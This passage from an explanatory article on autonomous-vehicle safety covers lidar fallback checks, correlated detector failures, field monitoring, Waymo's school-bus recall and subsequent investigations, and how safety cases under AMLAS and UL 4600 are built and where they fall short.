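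A checker for an emergency brake can work in a similar way. It groups nearby lidar points into clusters and brakes if a cluster above a certain size is in the vehicle's path and within its stopping distance. It does not have to recognise the object as a pedestrian. Correct code contributes a great deal here because people write the checker's rules, so engineers can specify them, test them and perhaps prove them correct, as with other software. Volvo's own emergency braking could have been a second safeguard in Tempe, but Uber's system switched it off.

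Such rules can also fail. Steam or spray can produce a cluster of lidar points, and a size limit that filters out a plastic bag might also filter out a person lying down. The fallback that Aslam and colleagues propose identifies pedestrians as cylinders and vehicles as rectangles, but they have not yet tested the switch from the learned models to this fallback.

Some safeguards do not depend on perception. *Planning for Mistakes* mentions fences along a driverless train's track and platform doors that open only when a train is there. Road vehicles share the street with everyone else, so lower speed is often the best substitute.

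### When redundancy fails

Suppose two detectors each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each detector.

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both detectors miss a person |
|---|---|
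| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 917 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 198 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the detectors' misses makes joint misses 11 times as common as they would be if the detectors erred independently. Adding more detectors may not help. Three independent detectors would all miss 1 person in a million, but if every such detector misses the same 1 person in 1,000, the joint miss rate cannot fall below that.

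Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes because they are exposed to the same gaps and wrong labels and learn the same shortcuts. Using different sensors removes some of these causes. Lidar supplies its own light, for example, so it can detect people on an unlit street. But if annotators draw boxes on camera images and software transfers them to the lidar data, anyone the annotators overlooked is unlabeled in both training sets. Heavy smoke can also block both sensors.

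*Planning for Mistakes* therefore recommends a second model that is largely independent and trained for a different task. A team can measure the remaining correlation by running both models on the same test recordings and counting how often both miss. Unless the team assumes the models fail independently, showing that joint misses are rarer than 1 in 10,000 requires as large a test as showing the same miss rate for a single detector.

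### Learning from the field

The National Academies call for an "outer loop", in which developers collect new situations from operation, retrain the system and release it again. Vehicles can't keep everything they record. The sensors in Aslam and colleagues' project produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, so a hundred such vehicles would generate some 670 terabytes a day if each drove 200 kilometres. Software on the vehicle therefore saves recordings around particular events, such as hard braking, a disagreement between sensors or a request for help from a remote operator.

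Engineers then rank the events by possible harm and frequency. A near miss with a child takes priority over a hundred needless stops for steam. The engineers replay each recording to find the component that failed, because more training images won't fix a bad planning rule. After changing the model or the rules, they repeat the earlier tests and release the new version to part of the fleet first.

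After changing one component, developers have to test the whole vehicle, because the change can make an older component behave differently.

### The school-bus recall

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo vehicles slowed down or stopped for such a bus but drove on while its signals were still on.

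Waymo's software included a feature to keep its vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove it on to clear the road.

By Waymo's account, the vehicles had already responded to the bus, and the problem arose because a new prediction method was combined with an older rule. Nothing in it suggests that perception was the cause. The form's field for the cause is blank, as in the 2026 recalls. The new prediction method may have worked exactly as its developers specified.

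Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event, it had installed the correction on all affected vehicles. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

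NHTSA had opened its own evaluation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's description of the incident, a vehicle stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off.

Waymo said it believed the correction made its vehicles better than human drivers in this situation, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Another incident followed on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The fallback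 of asking a person worked as designed until the person gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo responds that it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

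A query does not establish that the correction failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, and the query came almost a year later. If there had been 12 incidents in the first period and 20 in the second, most would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than two thirds. A fair comparison requires the number of times the vehicles met a stopped school bus in each period. Citations are also an incomplete measure, since the first event Waymo found did not lead to one.

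### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "the vehicle brakes in time for people in its path", and divides this into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the team produces evidence and an argument that it is sufficient. UL 4600, a US standard, covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product. According to the National Academies, it requires evidence and logical reasoning for every safety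 claim. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular test.

For the pedestrian detector, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle computes the function that the team tested | Comparison of training and vehicle software on recorded frames | The frames exercise all the relevant code |
| The data cover the operational design domain | Counts of combinations, label audits | The list of factors is complete |
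| The miss rate is below the limit in every slice | Tests on independent recordings | The recordings resemble the road |
| The lidar checker catches most remaining misses | Tests of both components together | Joint failures are as rare on the road as in the tests |

The first row of this safety case contributes little to the other three. The case also shows the main weakness of safety cases: a well-organized argument can rest on assumptions nobody has tested. If a team assumed its detectors missed objects independently when the correlation between them was 0.1, its estimate of joint misses would be 11 times too low, yet every step of the argument could still look sound.

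Supporters reply that every decision to release a vehicle rests on assumptions, and that a safety case at least records them where a reviewer can challenge them. UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking their claims after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator sets a limit on a field measurement, such as the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus. If the measurement exceeds the limit, the claim is wrong and the team has to revise the case or the vehicle.

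Monitoring works well for failures that leave a trace, such as a vehicle passing a school bus. It works less well when every sensor misses a person, because no monitor raises an alarm and the indicator stays at zero. To measure those misses, a team has to label a random sample of ordinary recordings, including those in which the vehicle detected nothing unusual, though it can still count only the people the annotators find.
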